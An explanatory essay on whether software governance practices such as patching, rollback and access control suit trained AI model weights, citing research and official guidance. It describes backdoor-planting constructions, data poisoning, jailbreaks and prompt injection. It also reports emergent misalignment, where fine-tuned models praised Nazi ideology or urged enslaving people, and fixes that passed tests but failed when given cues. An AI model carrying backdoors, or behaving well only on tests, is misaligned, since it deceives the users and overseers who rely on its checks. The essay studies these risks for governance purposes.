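# Governing trained AI models as if they were conventional software

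## What trained weights are and what software governance assumes

Governments and companies spent decades working out how to keep conventional software safe, and they now apply much of that practice to artificial intelligence. They ask AI developers to patch faults, delete data, label versions, roll back bad updates, reward outsiders who report flaws, and control who can access what. These practices were developed for code that people write. A modern AI model consists mostly of weights, a very large set of numbers that a training procedure sets and that determine how the model turns input into output. Officials, engineers and researchers disagree about how much this difference matters for rules, and the answer may well vary from one practice to the next.

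### From training run to chatbot

Suppose a shop wants a chatbot to answer customers' questions about their orders. An AI developer builds the model for it, starting with a program that the developer's engineers write as they would any other software. The program sets the model's structure, which is the number of weights and the arithmetic that combines them with the input. The weights start as random numbers.

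Training then repeats one step many times. The program feeds the model a stretch of text, split into tokens (words or pieces of words), and the model computes a probability for every token that might come next, p(xₜ₊₁ | x₁…xₜ; θ), where x₁…xₜ is the text so far and θ is all the weights. The program scores the result with a loss, L = −log p(xₜ₊₁ | x₁…xₜ; θ), which is small when the model gave a high probability to the token that actually came next in the text. It uses calculus to find whether slightly increasing each weight would raise or lower the loss, then moves all the weights a little in the direction that lowers it: θ ← θ − η∇L, where ∇L lists the slope of the loss for each weight and η is a small step size. Nobody picks the value of any weight, and a step based on one sentence also changes weights that the model uses to answer questions on unrelated subjects.

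The training text is far too long for anyone to check by reading. FineWeb, a popular dataset of web pages, contains about 11.25 trillion words, which would take a person over 85,000 years to read at 250 words a minute.

After this first large training run, the model can continue a text but does not work well as a shop assistant. The developer therefore does post-training, which is further training that shapes how the model responds to users. The model learns from example conversations and from scores on its own answers until it mostly follows instructions and declines certain requests. A refusal is therefore a tendency in the weights, and no engineer can point to a line of code that produces it. The shop may also fine-tune the model, which means training it further on a smaller dataset, such as the shop's past support chats. Fine-tuning uses the same kind of training step as the first run,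 though some methods leave the original weights unchanged and train a small additional set.

Training produces a file of numbers. The developer and the shop add software around it to make a product. The shop writes a system prompt, standing instructions that go into the model's input before the customer's text ("discuss only orders and returns"). Filters check the model's input and output. Tools let the model look up a parcel, and permissions limit which tools it can use. The serving system loads the weights, runs the arithmetic, picks each next token (usually by a weighted random draw, so the same question can get different answers) and keeps the logs. Agents, systems that carry out tasks with little human supervision, need more of this software. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (Australian Cyber Security Centre, 2026), by cyber security agencies from five countries, lists external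 tools, data sources, memory and planning workflows alongside the model.

| Part of the chatbot | What it consists of | Ordinary code? |
|---|---|---|
| Training program | Instructions that engineers wrote | Yes |
| Weights | Numbers that training set | No |
| System prompt | Plain-language text | No, though people can edit it exactly |
| Filters | Written rules, or small trained models | Sometimes |
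| Tools, permissions, serving system | Programs, account checks, logs | Yes |

System prompts only partly fit the assumptions of software governance. The UK government's *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* (2025) recommends that developers keep an audit log of changes to system prompts, which is easy because a prompt is a short text. But the log records only how the prompt changed, not how the model responds to the new version, which depends on the weights.

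Who holds the file also matters. A hosted model runs only on computers that its provider controls or contracts for. Anyone can download, run and alter an open-weight model, but people learn much less from reading its weights than from reading an open-source program's source code.

### Six concepts and their assumptions

The shop also runs plenty of conventional software, and its order system shows how the six concepts normally work.

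Suppose an order system charges the wrong tax on gift cards. A programmer traces the error to a few lines, rewrites them, and tests the rest of the program. A change like this, meant to correct one fault and leave everything else as it was, is called a patch. Patching relies on being able to change the faulty part alone. Sometimes a patch also breaks something that worked before, which is called a regression, and the tests are meant to catch it.

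Administrators delete data from conventional software by location. When a customer asks the shop to erase her details, an administrator removes the rows under her account number and waits for the old backups to expire. This assumes that a record is stored in a specific place and can be erased by clearing that place.

A version number such as 4.2 identifies one exact build of a program. Engineers can compare cryptographic hashes (short fingerprints computed from a file) to confirm that two machines hold the same build. Testers and auditors routinely assume that each version number also corresponds to one behaviour, so they expect what they learned about 4.2 last month to still be true today.

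If version 4.3 of a shop's software starts losing orders, the shop reinstalls version 4.2. This rollback assumes that the issuer controls every copy and that the earlier version was good. The first assumption can fail for companies that sell programs for customers to install. They may have to attempt a recall, withdrawing or correcting the product after its distribution, and some customers will ignore it.

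Bug bounties pay outside researchers to report security flaws. This works only if the company's staff can reproduce a reported flaw and fix it. A researcher sends in the steps that trigger the flaw, an engineer repeats them and sees the same failure, and the company fixes the cause. Often the flaw also receives a public identifier in the Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) list, so that other firms can check whether they have it.

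Finally, access control assumes that code enforces the boundary. Before the order system displays an order, a line of code compares the account making the request with the account that placed the order. If they differ, the program shows nothing, regardless of what the request contains.

None of these assumptions always holds, even for ordinary code. Patches break things, backups keep rows that somebody meant to delete, and some bugs appear only under heavy load. The practices work because the assumptions hold often enough and engineers can usually find out when one has failed.

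Versions of all six already appear in guidance for AI. The UK government asks developers and operators for patches, secure disposal, version control, a "known good state" to restore after an attack, a published policy for receiving vulnerability reports, and access controls on models and data. The drafters seem to have expected some trouble with patching, since they ask for patches only "where possible" and say developers need contingency plans for when they can't provide an update.

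### Is AI software?

People who object to this borrowing often call it a category error. The philosopher Gilbert Ryle used the label "category mistake" in *The Concept of Mind* (1949), apparently for the first time, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Category Mistakes*. One of his examples, as summarized in EBSCO's *The Concept of Mind by Gilbert Ryle*, is a person who takes "the university" to be an entity in the same sense as its colleges, libraries and laboratories. In arguments about AI, the phrase is used more loosely to mean putting a thing into a class whose usual properties it lacks. This looser meaning fits better here, because weights are a file on a computer and it makes sense to call them software, but a person who does so may still expect the wrong things of them.

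David Manheim first argued that AI is simply not software. A few weeks later, in *Technologies and Terminology*, he gave up part of that claim after a reader commented that an AI system is software in roughly the way a human being is chemistry. Describing a person as chemistry is accurate but does little to explain why they did something. Abram Demski, who contributed much of the revised argument, adds that a hardware enthusiast could have correctly insisted that a program is only a configuration of circuits, yet failed to foresee that programming would become a profession with its own concepts. Manheim thinks deep learning is a shift of the same size. Every large software project has people who understand at least large sections of it, but nobody understands the weights of a large model to that extent.

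One reply is that a very large spreadsheet is also hard to debug. Another is that early electronics looked inscrutable until engineers learned to build it from reliable parts. Manheim accepts that the same could happen with trained models but doubts that it will. For governance, the more important limit is that the argument does not identify which software rules fail, though it gives good reason to describe models at a level above code. For example, a rule about who may copy a file from a server can be applied without understanding what the numbers in the file do.

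Others who think the software frame is misleading start from what the public believes about bugs: that a mistake in the code causes a fault, that a careful reader can find it, that a fixed bug stays fixed, that the same input gives the same result, and that a developer can build to a specification. They argue that each belief is wrong, or nearly so, for a trained model. Faults come mostly from the combined effect of huge amounts of data. Developers who retrain a model to remove some behaviour can confirm only that it is gone for the prompts they tried. A missing capital letter or an extra question mark can change an answer, and users sometimes discover abilities that the developer did not know about. These are empirical claims, and some are weaker than others. With random sampling turned off and everything else held fixed, a model can in principle give exactly the same output for the same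 input, and researchers can trace some behaviours to structures inside a model, though only in part.

Programmers tend to object that contrasting trained weights with ordinary software makes ordinary software seem more orderly than it is. Many conventional bugs come from odd interactions between code, data and hardware, and many return after being fixed. Running a model means executing code, and an engineer could compile the weights into a program as constants. The line between code and data was never firm, since a compiler takes code as its data. Some of these critics also worry that people who stop thinking of AI as software will drift into philosophy and neglect problems they could fix.

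The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) took a similar position in August 2023. CISA officials Lai and Spring wrote in *Software Must Be Secure by Design, and Artificial Intelligence Is No Exception* that "AI is a type of software system," and so its makers must treat customers' security as a core requirement from the first design to the end of the product's life. They said that programs that open model files should guard against hidden malicious code, AI engineers should adopt CVE identifiers, and models and their data should appear in software bills of materials, which list a software product's components. Two months later, CISA and 13 other governments extended their shared secure-by-design principles to makers of AI models, according to Axios' *CISA lays out how to practice secure-by-design* (2023).

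Lai and Spring's best argument is that someone who wants to change a model's output can craft a deceptive input, but can also use well-established methods to break into the server that runs it. A clever defence of the model is wasted if the server is left unsecured. They concede, however, that inputs that fool a model are "practically different" from the input errors that programmers already know how to check for. They also concede that, because attackers can sometimes extract training data from a model, a risk-neutral policy would restrict access to the model as tightly as access to the data. An ordinary program that has only processed records does not need such a policy.

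In the same year, another US agency, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), instead emphasised how AI risks differ from those of traditional software, listing differences in an appendix to *AI RMF 1.0*, its voluntary risk framework. Several entries apply directly to patching: changes during training may fundamentally alter performance, testers have difficulty deciding what to test, and nobody can predict or detect side effects "beyond statistical measures". The programmer who fixed the gift-card tax could read the changed lines and see which other functions used them, whereas a model's developer can only sample its behaviour and estimate the side effects of a change.

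Michael Hsu, who headed the US regulator of national banks until February 2025, thinks AI fits several categories badly at once. Banks govern models, software and outside services under separate rules, Hsu explains in an essay for the Systemic Risk Centre (2025). Model rules cover calculations, software rules cover the building and running of programs, and third-party rules cover what a bank buys from vendors. ChatGPT calculates an output from an input, carries out tasks, and comes from a vendor. A bank that applies only the model rules will miss the risks of the other two kinds. A bank that applies all three may still miss whatever is peculiar to AI, and Hsu names five such properties:

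- Users can instruct it in everyday language. This also opens the way to jailbreaks (inputs that get a model to produce what its developer trained it to refuse) and to prompt injection (text in material a model reads that the model wrongly treats as an instruction).
- Its inner workings resist interpretation.
- Its outputs go well beyond anything that someone programmed.
- It can take actions through tools.
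- Banks depend on outside suppliers for it to an unusual degree.

Hsu sees three likely responses. A bank can force AI into its existing processes, perhaps with a committee to coordinate them. It can modify and combine its existing frameworks case by case, so that a purchased coding assistant, for example, falls under the software and vendor rules but not the model rules. Or it can build a separate framework for AI from first principles. Hsu doesn't recommend one of the three, but urges banks and supervisors to judge by outcomes and revisit the choice often. The evidence that misclassification is costly comes from elsewhere in finance. Before 2008, AAA ratings covered very different securities, and in 2023, deposit categories hid the risk of a run on Silicon Valley Bank. These cases make it plausible that a coarse category can hide danger until a crisis, but neither involves AI, and Hsu reports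 no bank that has lost money by misclassifying AI.

Official positions since then have mostly combined the two views. The UK government wrote in 2025 that AI "has distinct differences to software", but told readers to treat its AI code as an addendum to its software code. That August, NIST described AI risks in a concept paper as "distinct from traditional software" (quoted in Waters, 2025, *Proposed NIST Cybersecurity Guidelines Aim to Safeguard AI Systems*), yet it planned to select controls from its existing security catalogue, then modify and supplement them. As of May 2026, CISA, the Australian Cyber Security Centre and their partners still held that AI systems are "fundamentally IT systems" because they run on software and hardware and operate over networks. They also warned that agents are harder to secure than traditional digital systems and may bypass system-level instructions to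 reach a goal.

Much of the disagreement arises because people are discussing different parts of the system. Most of what Lai and Spring ask for concerns files, servers and dependencies, where software practice plainly applies, while Manheim is discussing the weights. They still disagree about whether a regulator facing a new problem in the weights should start by amending the software rule or write a new one.

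Whether or not a trained model is called "software", a governance concept breaks when its assumption fails and the failure changes what the rule achieves. Suppose the shop's chatbot words its answers differently from one day to the next under a single version name. This does no harm if the shop uses the name only to check its bill. But if a regulator approved that version on the strength of a safety test, and the test no longer describes what customers receive, the approval no longer serves its purpose. Or suppose a customer gets the chatbot to ignore its system prompt and ask the order system for a neighbour's order. If the order system still compares the accounts, access control holds and the customer gets nothing. If the system prompt was the only barrier, the customer sees the neighbour's address.

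## Formal and conceptual arguments for a difference

A developer who adjusts a model's weights usually can't change one behavior and leave the rest alone, as the programmer who fixed the gift-card tax could by changing a few lines. Basic calculus is enough to show why.

### Why a change to the weights spreads

Suppose a model with weights θ gives a single number, f(x), for an input x. The argument is the same for a language model, which gives one number for each possible next token. A developer dislikes the output on one input, a, and takes one training step to correct it. As before, L is the loss and η is the step size. The slope L′(f(a)) is how fast the loss rises as the output rises. The gradient ∇f(a) lists, for each weight, how fast the output on a would change if that weight increased. By the chain rule, the training step subtracts η·L′(f(a))·∇f(a) from the weights.

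Now take another input, b, which the developer never looked at. The same weights produce its output, and it has its own gradient, ∇f(b). To find how far a small step moves the output on b, multiply each weight's change by its entry in ∇f(b) and add up the results:

change in f(b) ≈ −η · L′(f(a)) · ⟨∇f(a), ∇f(b)⟩

The angle brackets denote an inner product, which multiplies two lists entry by entry and sums the products. If a and b depend on no weights in common, every product is zero and the step doesn't change the output on b. If they share weights, that output usually changes, because nothing in the training step makes the products cancel.

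In *Input Similarity from the Neural Network Perspective*, Charpiat, Girard and colleagues (2021) define when two inputs, a and b, are similar for a given network. They adjust the weights just enough to move the output on a by a small amount ε, and measure how far the output on b moves. It moves by approximately ε·⟨∇f(a), ∇f(b)⟩ / ‖∇f(a)‖², where f is the network's output and ∇f is its gradient with respect to the weights.

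The effect is easy to check in a model with two weights, f(x) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, where the gradient with respect to the weights is the input itself. Let the weights be w = (1, 1) and the inputs a = (1, 0) and b = (0.8, 0.6). The model outputs 1 on a and 1.4 on b, but the developer wants 0 on a. The smallest weight change that achieves this lowers the first weight by 1, giving w = (0, 1), and the output on b falls from 1.4 to 0.6. The formula predicts this fall of 0.8 exactly, because the inner product of a and b is 0.8 and the model is linear.

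An if-statement placed in front of the model ("if the input is a, return 0; otherwise run the model") would have changed only the output on a. The output on (0.99, 0.01), which a user might well regard as the same question, would have stayed at 1, whereas the new weights lower it to 0.01. The spread to other inputs that damages b therefore also corrects rewordings of a, and somebody who wants a chatbot to stop misstating the refund policy needs some of that spread. But nobody chose how much the new weights would change the output on each of the other inputs.

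The developer could also keep the output on b unchanged. Setting w = (0, 7/3) gives 0 on a and still 1.4 on b, but it changes the output on (0, 1) from 1 to 2.33. With two weights, the developer can fix only two outputs at will. Large models have far more weights, so their developers can hold many outputs steady at once, but only for inputs they thought to include.

Real models aren't linear, but versions of the formula exist for them. In the thesis *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025), Yi Ren derives one for classifiers and tests it on handwritten digits. After one training step on a "4", the network became more likely to classify a "9" as a "4", while its predictions for a "0" hardly changed. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026), a paper on models that refuse harmless requests, uses the same formula to study how training on one prompt affects another. The paper considers only the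 first token of the reply, because whole replies make the mathematics much harder.

All these versions drop terms that are small when the step is small. Ren accepts that the dropped terms can matter over a long run of training. *Linearization Explains Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models* (2026) adds that earlier researchers had assumed, without measuring it, that a fine-tuned model stays close enough to the original for the approximation to hold. The formula therefore explains why changes spread, but it predicts the result of thousands of steps much less reliably.

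Developers can also calculate an edit and write it directly into the weights. *Knowledge in Superposition* (Hu, Cao and colleagues, 2024) analyzes how such edits affect unrelated facts. The editing methods it studies treat part of the model as a store that returns a value when given a key, and they compute the weight change that makes one key return a new value. The disturbance to an unrelated fact is a sum over all the edits, where each term is the size of the edit times the overlap between the edited fact's key and the unrelated fact's key. This overlap is an inner product, after some rescaling. If every overlap were zero, a developer could make any number of edits without disturbing unrelated facts.

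Hu and colleagues found that the directions representing different features overlapped in every layer of every model they examined, across six model families. They attribute this to the models having too few neurons to keep all the features separate. Three neurons can represent three features in directions at right angles to each other, but if they represent six, some of the directions must overlap a little. Larger models, which have more room for separate directions, showed less overlap.

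### "Changing Anything Changes Everything"

Engineers ran into this in practice well before chatbots. *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems* (Sculley, Holt et al., 2015) describes experience at Google with systems that make predictions from many input signals. If one signal starts to behave differently, retraining may change how the system uses all the others. Adding or removing a signal, changing a learning setting, or selecting different data can have the same effect. The paper calls this the CACE principle, for "Changing Anything Changes Everything".

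In conventional software, engineers limit the effects of changes through encapsulation. Other code can reach a component only through a defined interface, so engineers can safely change its internals. Sculley and colleagues argued that such boundaries are hard to enforce in machine learning because people use it precisely when they can't express the desired behaviour as logic.

The paper's claim that "changing anything changes everything" is a slogan, supported by experience but not measurements. Its warnings about remedies have aged better. One tempting remedy is to leave a model alone and train a small second model to correct its mistakes, which is about as close to a patch as machine learning gets. But the correction depends on the first model's particular errors, so later improving the first model can make the whole system worse. Accepting that changes will spread, Sculley and colleagues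 also suggest monitoring predictions to detect where.

### Backdoors that inspection cannot find

Software companies often have a second person read code before release. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* that, for some networks, having an auditor read the weights in the same way can't protect against a dishonest developer. In their example, a bank hires a company to train a model for approving loans. The company delivers an accurate model but keeps a secret key, which lets it get any application approved by making a tiny change, perhaps in the last digits of the amount.

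The paper gives two ways to plant such a backdoor. One works on any classifier and uses digital signatures, which only the holder of a secret key can produce but anyone can verify. The company adds a signature check that runs beside the model. If part of an application forms a valid signature of the rest, the check overrides the model's answer. Without the key, nobody can feasibly find even one input on which the altered model differs from the original, so testing won't reveal the backdoor. The proof assumes only that one-way functions exist, which are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse, and most of cryptography already depends on that assumption. But an auditor who opened the file might notice the signature check, because this construction doesn't hide it.

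The other construction also defeats that auditor, but only for simple networks with one hidden layer. That layer's weights are drawn at random and then fixed, and training sets only the output layer. In the main version, each hidden unit takes the cosine of a random mixture of the inputs. The dishonest company draws the mixtures from a slightly different distribution, with a faint periodic pattern along a secret direction. Adding the key to an input then flips the sign of the cosines, and therefore the decision.

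Goldwasser and colleagues proved that distinguishing the backdoored weights from honestly trained ones is at least as hard as certain problems about finding short vectors in lattices, regular grids of points in many dimensions. Cryptographers assume such problems are hard when they design encryption to withstand quantum computers. If that assumption is right, no auditor with a feasible amount of computing power can find the backdoor, even with access to the weights, the training data and the random numbers.

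A code reviewer can ask what a line is for and reject it if the answer is unconvincing. An auditor cannot do this with the weights of this type of network, because even honestly generated weights are random numbers with no purpose that anyone could explain. If the bank distrusts the supplier, a certificate that an auditor inspected the weights and found nothing would therefore give it little assurance. The bank would do better to control the training, for example by supplying the random numbers itself. It could also neutralise a backdoor without finding it by adding noise to each application and averaging the model's answers, provided that it knows roughly how large a change the key makes.

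Goldwasser and colleagues call their result for simple networks a proof of concept. Developers of practical networks start from random weights but then train all the layers, and it is an open question whether the hidden backdoor could survive that training. They do show that the signature backdoor can survive further training, since any network can be rebuilt so that it computes the same outputs and gradient descent leaves it unchanged. The hidden backdoor is also easy to steal, because anyone who sees one altered application next to the original can work out the key.

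A newer result, *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026), limits how far the worry extends. Most research on backdoors in language models concerns poisoning, where an attacker plants examples in the training data. The paper proves that a backdoor can't have cryptographic protection if it enters only through the labels of those examples. If training can teach the model to recognise the trigger from a certain number of examples, a defender with as many examples can run the same training and learn the trigger too. In tests on four language models with 7 to 9 billion weights, the attacker could install the backdoor and the defender could learn the trigger when the secret key was simple, but neither succeeded when the key was designed to be infeasible to learn.

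This offers limited reassurance because the defender needs representative examples of inputs that trigger the backdoor, and a careful attacker will make those very rare. Kaneko's proof also doesn't cover an attacker who tampers with the random numbers or writes the backdoor directly into the weights.

### Open models and open-source software

Backdoors are not the only reason to doubt that openness helps models in the way it helps code. In *Can Open Be Too Open?*, Zingg, Tramèr and colleagues (2026) consider fully transparent language models, whose developers publish the weights, training data and training code. These models should be the easiest for outsiders to scrutinize, yet the researchers find four differences from open-source software.

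**Limited reproducibility.** Anyone who doubts that a program came from its published source code can often rebuild it and compare the two files bit by bit. Retraining a large model is too expensive for almost everyone, and a second run on the same data would almost certainly give different weights. Researchers have made training verifiable for models with about a billion weights, but the method isn't yet efficient enough for frontier models. Users therefore have to trust that the published weights came from the published data.

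AI models are harder to patch than conventional software. Most software patches change a few lines and reach users through app stores or automatic updates. With a model, fine-tuning and unlearning (methods that try to make a model behave as if it had never learned something) may only hide the fault, and Zingg and colleagues see retraining from scratch as the only way to be certain it is gone. Updates are also harder to distribute, because people who run a model offline may never hear of them, and those who have fine-tuned their copy may be unable to apply them.

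A flaw in conventional software usually endangers the people who run it, so they have a reason to install the fix. A jailbreak of an AI model can endanger third parties instead. Someone who uses one to get instructions for a weapon wants to keep the vulnerable version, and the possible victims, who may never have used the model, are not protected when law-abiding users update.

**Low interpretability.** Programmers write code for other people to read, but a model's weights don't show what the system does in any comparable way. Even automated tools can't search the training data deeply enough to find flaws reliably. Low interpretability also hinders attackers, who can't be sure beforehand what their poisoned data will do.

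The argument about third parties is strong for open-weight models and much weaker for hosted ones, because a provider can replace a hosted model for everyone at once. The argument also applies outside AI. Criminals use hijacked home routers to attack other people's websites, and the routers' owners may never notice. Unlike those owners, though, a person misusing a model wants to keep the flaw.

Zingg and colleagues stress that their analysis reflects current models and tools. A good scanner for hidden backdoors in training data would make published data far more useful. Secure hardware that certifies which code and data produced a set of weights would too, although users would then have to trust the chip maker. Limited reproducibility and low interpretability are thus partly due to gaps in today's tools. Better tools would not by themselves stop the effects of a weight change from spreading,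 though they might help developers predict those effects.

### Is it only a difference of degree?

Some programmers think this contrast makes ordinary software look too orderly and see only a difference of degree. They have plenty of evidence. Sculley and colleagues themselves cite the trading firm Knight Capital, whose system lost $465 million in 45 minutes, apparently because of obsolete code that nobody had removed. Security patches also fail. *Characteristics, Root Causes, and Detection of Incomplete Security Bug Fixes in the Linux Kernel* (2025) identifies three common causes: the developer misread the crash, overlooked similar modules or introduced a new error. Li and Paxson (2017), in *A Large-Scale Empirical Study of Security Patches*, collected more than 4,000 fixes for some 3,000 vulnerabilities, and Qi, Li and Wang (2026), in *Why Not Fix It Once and for All?*, study vulnerabilities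 with several patches each.

People who doubt this difference can also cite a theorem suggesting that nobody can fully verify ordinary software either. Henry Gordon Rice proved in 1951 that no method can decide, for every possible program, whether the program has a given property of behaviour, except for trivial properties that all programs have or none do. For example, if a checker could always tell whether a program will ever leak a password, it could also be used to tell whether any harmless program P ever ends. We could write a new program that runs P to the end and then leaks a password, so that it leaks the password only if P ends. But Alan Turing had already shown that no method can decide whether a program ends for all programs.

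Some writers apply the theorem to AI. *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (2024) uses it to argue that no procedure can check an arbitrary model against a standard for its outputs. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) concludes that no verifier could certify a fully general AI over all possible inputs. But the theorem applies equally to the shop's order system, so it can't show that AI is different.

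If anything, Rice's theorem fits a trained network less well than it fits conventional software. A fixed network that reads inputs of limited length does a fixed amount of arithmetic and always stops, so a computer could in principle answer questions about its output, though the search may take far too long. *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks* (2021) shows that deciding whether a network can give a certain kind of output for some allowed input is NP-complete even with one layer, so no known method is fast in every case. An agent that keeps writing notes and reading them back, with no limit on memory or time, is closer to the programs that Rice's theorem covers.

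Rice's theorem is also less of an obstacle to programmers than it seems, because they need to verify only their own programs and can write them in ways that make this easier. They can also design their programs to reduce entanglement. *Exploring the Structure of Complex Software Designs* maps which parts of Linux and the Mozilla web browser depend on which others, and follows Mozilla through a redesign meant to make it more modular. Developers of large models have no comparably complete map. Hu and colleagues found that building a bigger model reduces overlap somewhat, but developers can't choose which facts stay separate.

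I think the programmers are right that the difference is one of degree, but it is large, and rules can depend on it. A duty to patch quickly makes sense if most patches work and tests catch most regressions, but it could make a product worse if patches often fail and tests miss much of the damage.

### What the proofs leave open about deployed models

The interference formula does not show whether anyone would notice the change. In the two-weight example, the output on b fell by more than half, but software that only checks whether the output is positive would treat b as before. Likewise, a small shift in a language model's probabilities often leaves the most likely token unchanged. Developers can also limit side effects by adding to the fine-tuning data examples of behaviour they want to keep. Experiments are needed to measure the side effects that remain.

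Goldwasser and colleagues showed that a dishonest developer could plant an undetectable backdoor, but this is not evidence that any deployed model contains one. Their proof also does not cover accidental faults, which nobody designed to escape detection. The NP-completeness result concerns the hardest cases, so checking a narrow property of a particular network may still be quick.

These results also concern the weights, but people use whole systems, which include software around the weights. The if-statement in front of the two-weight model is part of that software, and it does what its author intended on the one input it covers. A provider can enforce it on a hosted model, but anyone who downloads the weights can leave it out.

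## Experiments on patching behaviour in the weights

Suppose the shop's chatbot tells customers that they have 60 days to return goods, when the real limit is 30. The developer can fix this in three ways. It can fine-tune the model on examples of the right answer. It can find the weights that produce the wrong answer and edit them directly. Or it can leave the weights alone and change the surrounding software, for instance by stating the 30-day limit in the system prompt. The interference formula predicts that either of the first two fixes will also shift other answers, and experiments can measure by how much. In most of these experiments, researchers damaged a model on purpose and then tried to repair it.

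### Narrow training with broad effects

The best-known warning about further training is emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning a model on one narrow task makes it behave badly on unrelated ones. *Emergent Misalignment* (Betley et al., 2025) first reported it. *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* (Betley, Warncke et al., 2026) describes the original experiment and several later ones. The researchers fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests, each answered with code that contained a security flaw and no comment about it. As intended, the fine-tuned model wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time. But it also praised Nazi ideology, argued that AI should enslave people, and gave dangerous advice to a user who only mentioned being bored. On a set of selected questions, about 20% of its answers were misaligned, compared with none from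 the original GPT-4o. With the newer GPT-4.1, the share was about 50%.

This effect did not appear after training on secure code, or after training on the same insecure code in examples where the user had asked for it, say for a class on security. Models trained to comply with harmful requests did so, but they did not become broadly misaligned. Betley and colleagues therefore suspect that the intent implied by the examples matters more than their content.

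This is only an indirect test of patching, because no developer would patch a product with deliberately flawed code. Other results come closer. In *From Narrow Unlearning to Emergent Misalignment in LLMs*, Mushtaq, Ramakrishna and colleagues removed a model's refusals in one narrow domain, as a developer might do to please security professionals, and misalignment appeared in other domains. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) cites an earlier finding that even harmless fine-tuning raised the rate of harmful responses by 6.51% in models of the standard design. *Compression Precedes, Content Decides* (2026) reports emergent misalignment in reward models, which score answers during the post-training of other models. The reward models' general abilities hardly declined, so a developer who checked only those would have missed the misalignment.

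Researchers disagree about how common the effect is. Betley and colleagues found a rate of 20% on their eight main questions, which they had picked because the answers were interesting, but Schreiber and Goldstein point out that the rate was 6% on the 48 questions fixed in advance. Schreiber and Goldstein used 240 unfinished sentences, and compared each model trained on insecure code with a copy trained on secure code. They reproduced the effect in GPT-4o, and also tested 12 open-weight models, each in two training runs that differed only in their random seed. Only the 235-billion-weight model and one of the two 671-billion-weight versions showed the effect in both runs. Three more models showed it in only one. A developer who tests a patch on one training run and ships the result of another could therefore miss a side effect.

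By contrast, *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026) reports misalignment in every model and subject tested, at rates from about 17% to 35%. The choice of training data may explain part of this gap. In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) changed the format of training sets but kept the content the same, for example by turning bad medical advice into code that returns that advice. The misalignment rate fell by 52.5% on average.

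The scoring is also rough. Schreiber and Goldstein had language models grade the answers, and two of these graders agreed with each other only moderately (the correlation was about 0.6). Li's group also used a language model as a grader, and it agreed only moderately with people (again about 0.6).

### Can developers predict the damage?

A patch's side effects are much less of a problem if the developer knows where to look for them. One approach is to search inside the model. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) used a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a model's internal activity into many features that people can try to interpret. They found one that responded to quotations from morally questionable characters and called it the "toxic persona" feature. Strengthening it in GPT-4o produced misaligned answers, and weakening it in the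 damaged models suppressed them. They propose that the model learns many characters during its first training run, that training on bad answers strengthens the characters who would give such answers, and that these characters then answer unrelated questions too.

Li and colleagues think this explanation treats the model too much like a person. They measured how close each of 822 test prompts was to the fine-tuning data in the model's internal activity before fine-tuning. Prompts closer to the data got more harmful answers afterwards, with an average rank correlation of −0.73 between distance and harmfulness across 12 combinations of model and dataset. When they instead instructed a model to play an evil character, distance made no difference. They also tried to repair a model trained on bad medical advice by removing a "misalignment direction" found in a model trained on insecure code, but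 this made the model worse.

The two accounts may be partly compatible, since a model could have such characters and show them mainly on prompts that resemble the training data. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) still favours the persona account. For patching, Li's result is more immediately useful because it suggests which subjects to retest first. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) likewise found that the original model's activity on a prompt could predict how well aligned its answer would be after fine-tuning. But neither group tested ordinary product fixes, where the damage would probably be smaller and harder to predict.

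### Repairs that only pass the test

The damage can be easy to undo. Wang and colleagues took the GPT-4o model trained on insecure code and fine-tuned it on about 120 examples of secure code, which reduced its misalignment score to 0.1%. A similar amount of correct health advice reduced the score to 0.5% but did less to correct the original fault. The model repaired with health advice was still more likely to write insecure code than the one repaired with secure code. Wang and colleagues also caution that light fine-tuning may not fix other kinds of misalignment.

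Stopping fine-tuning early may prevent the misalignment altogether. Schreiber and Goldstein saved copies of each model during fine-tuning and looked for the last one with no statistically significant misalignment. On average, that copy had already learned 93% of the task. Betley and colleagues had doubted that this would work, because in the model they followed, skill at the task kept improving as misalignment grew. The two findings are easier to reconcile if a developer accepts losing the last few per cent of the skill. However, "no statistically significant misalignment" may mean that the test was too small to detect it.

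*An Emergent Mirage* (2026) gives another reason for caution. In its experiments, a difference in the length of the training answers explained much of why a few good examples at first seemed to erase the misalignment almost at once. After the researchers evened out the lengths, they could misalign and realign the models repeatedly.

*Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) reports the most worrying results for anyone who certifies a fix. The researchers tested three common remedies: diluting the bad data with good data, training on good data afterwards, and changing the training prompts so that the bad behaviour seems acceptable. All three worked on the standard questions. The researchers then added cues that resembled the bad training data, such as asking for the answer as a piece of Python text or changing the setting of a question about boredom from a road trip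 to a fishing trip.

| Remedy | Misaligned answers, standard questions | Misaligned answers, with a cue |
|---|---|---|
| Dilution: 20% poisonous fish recipes, 80% safe recipes (GPT-4o) | 0% | 1.4% to 8.7% on three questions about fish or the sea |
| Dilution: 20% insecure code, 80% good conversations (GPT-4o) | Below 0.4% | 22.3% |
| 10,000 good conversations after the insecure code (GPT-4o) | Near 0% | 0.41% |
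| Insecure code that users request for teaching (GPT-4.1) | Near 0% | 7.1% |

Later training on good data clearly did best, and many developers would accept a rate of 0.41%. The other remedies left models that would pass a standard test but fail customers who used certain words.

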